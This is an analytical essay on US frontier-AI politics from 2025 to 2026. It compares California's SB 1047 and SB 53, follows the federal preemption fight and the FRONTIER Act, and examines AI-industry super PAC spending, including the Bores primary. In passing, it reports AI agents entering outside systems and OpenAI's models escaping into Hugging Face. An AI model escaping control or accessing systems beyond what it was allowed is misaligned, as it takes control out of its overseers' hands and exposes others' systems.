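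Attention clearly affected the White House's agenda. In the weeks before the Accord, Trump called people who raised safety concerns "Traitors" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*. Then he invited the industry's leaders to sign a safety document. That change is hard to explain without the events of September, but company disclosures, new reports of agents entering outside systems, Coxon's post and Amodei's essay came so close together that it is even harder to say which of them mattered. Amodei's essay made it easier for Trump to act, since he could ask for promises that several companies had already said they were willing to make.

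The effect on the text was small. The Accord's most demanding layer, outside audits, was an older idea that had appeared in early drafts of SB 53 and in the EU's code. Slowing development was a newer idea, and it had the least support among officials and the fewest practical details. Under Kingdon's theory, we would expect it to drop out. In 2023, a binding order came about three months after the voluntary promises. By early December 2026, more than two months after the Accord, Trump had issued no such order and still favored self-policing.

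The timing is less certain. The White House was already negotiating with companies in August, so some agreement might have come later without any public alarm. An interview with the officials who drafted the Accord, or the date of its first draft, would be better evidence than any count of views or headlines.

Public interest had not faded by the November election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which over half of respondents called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. The question combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many of these voters cared about dangerous models and how many about electricity bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which created another opportunity for new rules. At the end of the month, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,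 giving the new Congress a more developed proposal to consider.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects the Democrats' effort to be difficult, because Congress moves slowly and Trump resists anything that might hold back the industry. Downs would add that voters have not yet had to weigh what they would give up. Amodei promises that progress will still seem fast under his plan, while opponents warn of delayed medical treatments and losing to China. Those arguments will matter more once a bill contains an actual limit.

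## Moving the decision between states, Congress, the White House and the courts

Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September 2026, and two months later Congress had still passed no law on frontier models. The American statutes that bind developers come from the states, so companies, campaigners and officials fight over who should write the rules as well as what the rules should require. This venue shopping doesn't quite fit Schattschneider's account, in which losers move a dispute upward to bring in more participants. Many of the AI companies that turned to Washington because they disliked state bills hoped to reduce the number of bodies with a say.

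### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills compared in the table, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 1047's reporting deadline comes from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The penalties come from the law firm Pillsbury and the bill tracker BillTrack50.

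| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train | Those whose models took more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut a model down fully, in place before training starts | None |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it, publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the rest on request | Write one, follow it and publish it, with redactions allowed |
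| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but a published summary of risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Models in internal use | Covered by the ban above | Regular confidential risk summaries to the state |
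| Cloud operators | Check whether customers plan to train a covered model | None |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have let the state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model, while SB 53 leaves the release decision to the company and requires it to explain its reasoning in public. The penalties also differ greatly. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing, the minimum for SB 1047 to apply, would have risked a $10 million penalty for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

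SB 53 still goes beyond a voluntary commitment, because it legally requires a large developer to follow its own published plan. The developer can change the plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the incident rules, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, probably would not have met that part of the definition.

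Governor Newsom changed his position between the two bills, while the legislature hardly changed its own. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it judged models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academic experts for advice, and on September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which cites the group's work in its opening findings.

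SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so it doesn't address the objection in Newsom's veto message. According to its findings, smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need another law. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that its lighter duties mattered more to him than which models it covered, though the experts' report and another year of AI progress may also have affected his decision.

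Other participants changed position too. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and never formally endorsed it, but it backed SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that frontier rules belonged in Washington. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called SB 53 and two similar state laws the right foundation for federal legislation and supported the annual outside audits that SB 53's legislative sponsor had dropped. Safety campaigners settled for less than they had first asked for. A California Legislature analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as the Secure AI Project and two groups that had also sponsored SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode.

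### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to SB 53. The act kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The governors of both California and New York thus signed disclosure rules but not a ban on dangerous releases. Illinois legislators passed a third frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026.

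The White House intervened against a Utah AI bill while it was still in the legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

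The letter seems to have mattered, since the bill had met little resistance until then, but state senators may have had their own objections. If the letter did stop the bill, the administration achieved its aim in Utah without a federal law. The bill's sponsor, Fiefia, still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

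In 2025, House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI laws altogether by putting a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. The proposal contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so the states could not have filled gaps left by Congress.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition to preemption (overriding state law with federal law). Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate champion, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. But prominent Republicans did oppose preemption. Senator Josh Hawley helped lead the opposition, and when the White House revived the idea of preemption that autumn, Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas came out against it, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

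President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal program that pays for internet access, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

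A president can't cancel a state law by order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict, and judges decide whether they conflict. The administration could sue, withhold money or argue that existing federal law already overrode state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took the third course on July 1, 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

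The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement describes how an agency reads the law, and a court can disagree. The statement might still work as a warning, because a state that expects to be sued has to weigh the cost of defending its law.

### Colorado changes its law before a court rules

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, not frontier safety, but it became the main test of the administration's campaign. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notifying people when a company uses AI. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

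The lawsuits may have pushed Colorado to act, but the state already had doubts. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original act, legislators voted in 2025 to delay it, and local businesses had spent two years asking for changes. The timing alone can't separate these causes, but a record of what legislators said in private about the lawsuits would help.

Whatever the cause, opponents of the 2024 act got a weaker law without winning in court, and the administration's legal theory stayed untested.

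### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Two members of the House then tried to write a federal law that could replace state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him, and wrote that she did so because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

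*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, criticized its preemption clause. The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze.

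Procedure was also a problem because the draft, as a single bill, could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors split it up, and the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They had narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of comments, and Public Knowledge now supported the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. This is better evidence of outside influence than most consultations provide, because a known critic came to support the bill after the sponsors revised it.

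The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from California's SB 53, including its threshold of 10^26 operations and its definition of catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But it would impose heavier duties. Large developers would need an outside audit every year, and the very largest would also need continuing review by a government-licensed organization. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

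The bill would also move power within the federal government. The Secretary's emergency order would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

In return, Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

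1. what developers disclose about catastrophic risks;
2. outside audits and verification of how they manage those risks;
3. incident reports to government.

States would keep their general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over what state agencies buy. State attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

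The clause is ambiguous because "new" could mean only obligations that a state adds after the bill passes, which would spare SB 53. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. On a literal reading, the three areas also leave out the strictest part of SB 1047, its ban on releasing dangerous models. A state could then lose the power to require a published safety plan but keep the power to forbid a release. Developers would probably reply that the federal emergency powers rule out a state ban.

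Whistleblower protection isn't in the three areas either, so California's protections would probably survive. That matters because the federal bill gives employees no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

### One state law under two versions of the bill

After the midterm elections, Trahan reworked the bill. According to her November 19 summary, the new version replaces the clause with floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one.

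Suppose a state requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to hire an outside auditor each year to check its safety plan, and a company in that state has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations.

| | July version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Is auditing an area the bill covers? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the federal audit rule apply to this company? | No, its model is below 10^26 | No, unless the new text lowers the threshold |
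| What happens to the state law? | It falls, because it imposes a new obligation on a developer | It survives, because it protects the public more than the federal rule does |
| Must the company hire an auditor? | No | Yes |

The July version leaves this gap because Section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal audit rule covers only large developers above the threshold. The gap could be wide, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the federal threshold and the July bill lets the Commerce Department raise that threshold but not lower it.

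The difficulty with floor preemption is deciding what counts as more protective. Suppose the same state law lets the company keep its audit report secret, while the federal bill makes developers publish a redacted copy. The state law would then be stronger on who needs an audit but weaker on public disclosure. A judge could compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. The bill's full text might settle which method applies, but Trahan has not released it.

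Trahan may also lose Obernolte as a partner over the November change. He had not signed on to it by the end of the month, and she may go ahead without him, Lau and colleagues reported. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, could veto the bill. Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House AI panel because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

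### The case for one rulebook and the case for state laws

Companies argue that a product sold in fifty states should not have to meet fifty sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave at a Washington panel. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He said such conflicts hurt small firms most and that some may stop serving the strictest states. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said a patchwork of state laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

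CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that rests on the trade group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so very little of the estimate measures the cost of obeying conflicting laws.

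The argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for frontier safety. Schruers's example concerns online services, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of very large companies and resemble each other. OpenAI describes these laws as harmonized and cites their similarity to argue for a federal law. It calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which states test the rules, Congress adopts them, and federal law then displaces state rules on the same risks. OpenAI's position is more demanding than the 2025 moratorium because it asks for strong federal duties before preemption, but it would still stop a state from responding to a frontier risk that Congress had missed.

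State legislators reply that they acted because Congress did not. Fiefia told the panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That complaint fits the June draft better than the July bill, whose preemption clause has no end date. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so he and the industry disagree less about frontier models than about children's safety, fraud and deepfakes.

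The overlap between SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act supports both the legislators' claim that states can work out rules for Congress to copy and OpenAI's claim that Congress can start copying them now. The dispute is over what states may do after Congress adopts those rules. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts, which already set aside state laws that a company can't obey without breaking federal law. That approach means years of litigation before companies know which rules apply. But under a fixed national rule, states would have to wait for Congress, which has not yet acted, each time the technology changes.

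Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted how comprehensive any law would be. Delay favors the states, and more state bills are likely in 2027 because Democrats won six more governorships in November and many candidates had promised action on data centers and digital surveillance.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Public Citizen had already opposed the June draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill, which it called a "disastrous proposal" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers,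 Workers, and Children*.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which apply to every industry. The plaintiffs want more than any legislature has approved, including California's when it passed SB 1047. A court is attractive to people who want that much because they need to convince a judge instead of a majority, the judge has to respond, and no governor can veto the ruling. They can also use executives' own statements as evidence. The complaint cites their warnings that AI could threaten humanity, which helped the companies to be taken seriously in Washington.

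The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. California's main unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and a nonprofit worried about future extinction may struggle to show that. Judges may also hesitate to halt an industry when legislators have considered frontier AI and chosen lighter rules. The nuclear critics who won the Calvert Cliffs case had an easier task because they asked the court to enforce a duty that a federal statute already imposed.

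The suit could affect the rules even if it fails. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which Democrats could use in the hearings they plan to hold. The suit also gives companies a new reason to want a federal law that shields them from such claims. The FRONTIER Act's July text would not shield them, because it preserves state laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers.

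## Election money and the split within the industry

The Congress elected in November 2026 will decide whether federal law overrides state AI rules. Investors, executives and employees in the AI industry spent heavily on that election, but they financed two rival networks. Both work mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

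### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have together given $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on election filings. The main committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. In October 2026, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who support data centers. The network says it wants one national framework for AI. HR NEWS (2026) explains that the industry uses this phrase to mean stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

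Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. Their network also has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values, plus a bipartisan one. The network supports transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes federal preemption of state laws.

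Each network includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, had about $50 million in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

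A nonprofit can hide the source of a super PAC's money even when the super PAC reports everything the law requires. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that $15.4 million of it came from Public First Action. A voter who looks up the donor finds only the nonprofit's name. Leading the Future's largest donors are public, but its spending is harder to follow. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies that used mail centers as their addresses. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that the committees were concealing who made their ads.

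Anthropic restricted its gift to policy education, according to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. That limits the company's direct role in campaigns, but if the gift pays for policy work that Public First Action would have done anyway, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million directly to the Public First super PAC, and five Anthropic colleagues gave another $2.15 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

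The networks' aims match the companies' positions, since OpenAI favors federal rules and Anthropic has backed state laws. Both companies say they are independent of the networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

Meta started its own super PAC to counter state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). In June 2026 two Democratic operatives created Guardrails Alliance to oppose Leading the Future. The new group's donors include current and former OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), so the split exists within some companies as well as between them.

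### The cryptocurrency model

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. Brown was a Democrat in a strongly Republican state, so he might have lost anyway, but other politicians could still conclude that opposing the industry was dangerous.

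The two campaigns also share people. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, has been Fairshake's spokesman, and his partner Zac Moffatt co-founded the consultancy Targeted Victory, which had close ties to the cryptocurrency campaign. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Build American AI sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy, much as a cryptocurrency group had done before grading candidates.

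A campaign like this doesn't need to persuade voters about AI regulation. Leading the Future's ads against New York legislator Alex Bores attacked his past job at the data company Palantir. Its ad for Texas candidate Chris Gober mentioned American technology investment but not AI. Voters might never connect either ad with AI regulation, but politicians who follow campaign finance would.

AI is harder to defend this way. Weigel noted in November 2025 that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was growing in both parties. Brown ran again in 2026, made data centers a central issue, and won a Senate seat.

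### Why the totals conflict

In its filings, the main committee, Leading the Future (2026), reported receiving $50.3 million between August 15 and December 31, 2025. The network gave its own total for the same months as $125 million, which probably includes pledges and money for groups that file separately. Adding up the committees' receipts would count some money twice, because $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big has raised came from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* page.

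Spending is even harder to measure. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) counted at least $44 million from the two networks by the end of June. Later counts differ more widely, as the table shows. The federal figure for Public First combines spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values, using Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* page. The other counts come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, from ynet, and from HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

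| What the figure covers | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against federal candidates, as filed by late November (first figure) and December 1 (second) | $37.3 million | $26.4 million | Citation Needed, Transformer |
| Each network's whole midterm effort | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| All groups on each side of the argument over regulation | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | ynet, crediting Politico |
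| General election only, to late October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | HR NEWS, crediting Sledge |

Leading the Future spent more than Public First according to federal filings, but the second and third counts show the reverse. Federal filings omit most issue advertising by nonprofits and spending on races for state office, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. These omissions probably explain much of the gap between $26.4 million and $63 million, but Public First's own figure can't be checked against a single public record. Politico's $27.9 million for the industry is lower than the filings for Leading the Future alone, so it must cover a shorter period or fewer kinds of spending.

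These totals exclude money that AI executives spent for other reasons. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, and his company xAI is one of the six that signed the White House Accord.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

Bores was the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and in October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target the next month. He remains the only federal candidate it has spent money to defeat. It spent $8.2 million against him, or 22 percent of the network's reported spending.

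Bores's supporters spent more. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* counted over $19 million from super PACs that favor AI safety rules. More than $13 million came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers. In later filings, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending $15 million.

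On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four points, 39 percent to 35.

AI groups were not the only ones spending on the race, which makes the result less clearly a defeat for the side that spent more on AI. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's attack ads, that brought the spending against Bores to more than $18 million, close to what his allies spent for him. Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and from his mentor, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler.

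Bores's position improved after the industry attacked him. When Leading the Future entered the race, the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10 percent chance of winning, against 61 percent for Lasher. The day before the vote, the figures were 31 and 68 percent. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, and polls in May put the gap at four points or less. The attacks brought him national press coverage and donations, which may have helped him more than the ads hurt him.

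Bores's four-point loss has several possible explanations. If the attack ads lowered his margin by five points and the supporting ads raised it by five, he would still have lost by four without any of the ads. If the attack ads lowered it by five and the supporting ads had no effect, he would have won by one without them. Only in the second case would the industry's money have decided the election. The networks' own polls don't help much. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that each side had a poll showing its ads were working, and that the two polls found starkly different results.

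It is unclear what Leading the Future gained, even if it did defeat Bores. Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centers, which no AI developer wants. Fortune (2026) reported that in his victory speech he told the two big AI companies he would not be taking his cues from either of them.

The network also lost donations over the race. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but decided against it after OpenAI employees objected. In an internal message obtained by the *New York Times*, he wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, also said he would not give again.

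### The retreat and the November results

The networks then largely stayed out of the general election. Sledge calculated that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, so it wasn't short of money.

Critics attribute the retreat to public hostility toward data centers and AI. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future instead says money has more effect in a primary, where it can make a little-known candidate familiar and shape the candidate's approach to AI policy. Both explanations are plausible. The primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, so spending there makes sense whatever the public thinks of AI. But Brockman and Conway would have had less reason to pull back without that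 hostility.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 won. These win rates are very weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future mostly chose people who were likely to win anyway. A hypothetical network that backed 40 candidates with a 95 percent chance each and eight with a 40 percent chance each should expect about 41 wins even if its spending had no effect.

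Leading the Future's spending on riskier races went badly. Its committees spent about $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Two Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina who had received more than $500,000 each also lost (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Republicans did badly across the country, so these defeats aren't good evidence that AI money hurt the candidates.

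Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Both will have a vote on any federal law that would override the state laws they worked on. But in a Florida House race, Public First's network put $857,000 behind a Republican who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future.

Winning candidates don't always agree with their backers. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, who said after winning that he wanted "federal guardrails" for AI. Both networks advertised for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who ended up favoring state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose.

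### How much AI mattered to voters

More than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers mattered to their vote, but only 23 percent called them crucial. Nazzaro and Frazin add in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, gasoline prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were not the top issue. People are more likely to say an issue mattered when asked about it by name, so ranking it against other issues is a better guide to its importance.

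Other survey evidence suggests that opposition to data centers helped the Democrats somewhat. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is an association at one point in time, and some people may have turned against data centers because they already disliked Republicans' handling of the economy or of technology companies. Controlling for party wouldn't fully remove that effect.

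NBC also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. That gives politicians some reason to support regulation, but none of these polls measured whether voters would notice a bill about outside audits of frontier models.

### What a study of 98 issues suggests

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner and four co-authors, tested the link between money and policy on a much larger scale. They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, and followed the 98 resulting issues through the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations. Policy on about 60 percent of the issues had not changed after four years. Differences in resources, such as lobbying budgets and campaign contributions, explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

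They didn't conclude that money is useless. Wealthy groups often worked alongside poorer ones and against other wealthy groups, so the resources on each side tended to balance. Existing policy also had a large advantage, and it reflected earlier contests that the wealthy may have won.

The first finding fits the AI networks closely, since much of their money went to opposite sides of the same race. The second is less comforting for both sides, because each needs Congress to act to get everything it wants. Without new legislation, Leading the Future can only defend the absence of federal duties, and Public First can only defend the state laws. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Preempting state laws also needs 60, unless supporters can attach it to a budget bill, as they tried to do in 2025.

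The study is a limited guide to 2026. Its data predate super PACs, which grew out of court rulings in 2010, and it measured influence over issues that lobbyists were already working on. If a legislator decides not to introduce a bill because of money, researchers may have no issue to study.

### Money that works by warning people

Deterrence is the strongest argument that Leading the Future's spending mattered more than the results suggest. A legislator who saw $8 million of attack ads run against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. She wouldn't say why, and the network wouldn't need to spend anything on her race.

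The threat of industry spending against any one legislator weakens as more legislators defy it. With $34 million left, Leading the Future could have paid for about four more campaigns of the size it ran against Bores. If four legislators sponsor strict AI bills, each can expect to be attacked, but if 40 do, the risk for each falls to about one in ten. Democrats weakened the threat to each of them in 2026 because so many ran against technology companies. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money.

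The RAISE Act itself may be a case of deterrence. Shortly after the first ads against Bores, Transformer reported that Hochul was considering weakening his bill, which she did in December 2025. But she had a new, milder model to copy in SB 53, so she might have weakened the bill without the ads. A better test would compare legislators who were about to sponsor AI bills when the ads began with similar legislators who had already sponsored them, to see whether the first group became more cautious.

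Donors may also gain access without changing anyone's position. According to Truthout, the investigative news site The Lever reported that all five members of the House Democrats' AI commission had received large amounts from super PACs, executives or investors linked to AI. Donors like to support people who are about to become powerful, so the members may have received the money because they were likely to lead on AI. The commission's leaders later rejected the June draft that would have blocked state AI laws, contrary to what Leading the Future wanted.

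### What a divided industry can still control

The election record makes it hard to argue that the AI industry has a policy monopoly over frontier AI. The two best-funded networks disagree about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all, and each has spent money to elect candidates who will oppose the other. Their dispute also drew attention to AI regulation, and Schattschneider would have expected that attention to bring in new participants.

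OpenAI and Anthropic are divided, but neither endorsed SB 1047, which included a ban on dangerous releases. Both networks are funded mainly by people who made their money in technology. Public First's published aims don't include a halt to development, although a large share of voters might accept one. Residents who oppose data centers have no comparable source of money. A contest between the two networks could therefore settle whether Washington or the states write the rules, while leaving out remedies that neither set of donors wants.

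Public Citizen calculated that the AI executives who met Trump at the end of September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects associated with him, according to Truthout. Some of them were on opposite sides of the fight over state laws, but they may simply have shared an interest in staying on good terms with the White House.

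## Testing, licensing and export controls: the influence of governments and outside evaluators

Campaign money can help decide who writes the rules for frontier AI, but the people writing them need to know what the models can do. Companies know the most about this, which is one reason officials defer to them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) contrasts AI with the internet, whose basic protocols came out of publicly funded research. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024, so governments can see little of what is coming. Companies' foresight is limited too, because they often learn what a model can do only after training it.

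In 2026 the US government tried to learn more about AI models by testing them before their release, and within two weeks it was also deciding who could use them.

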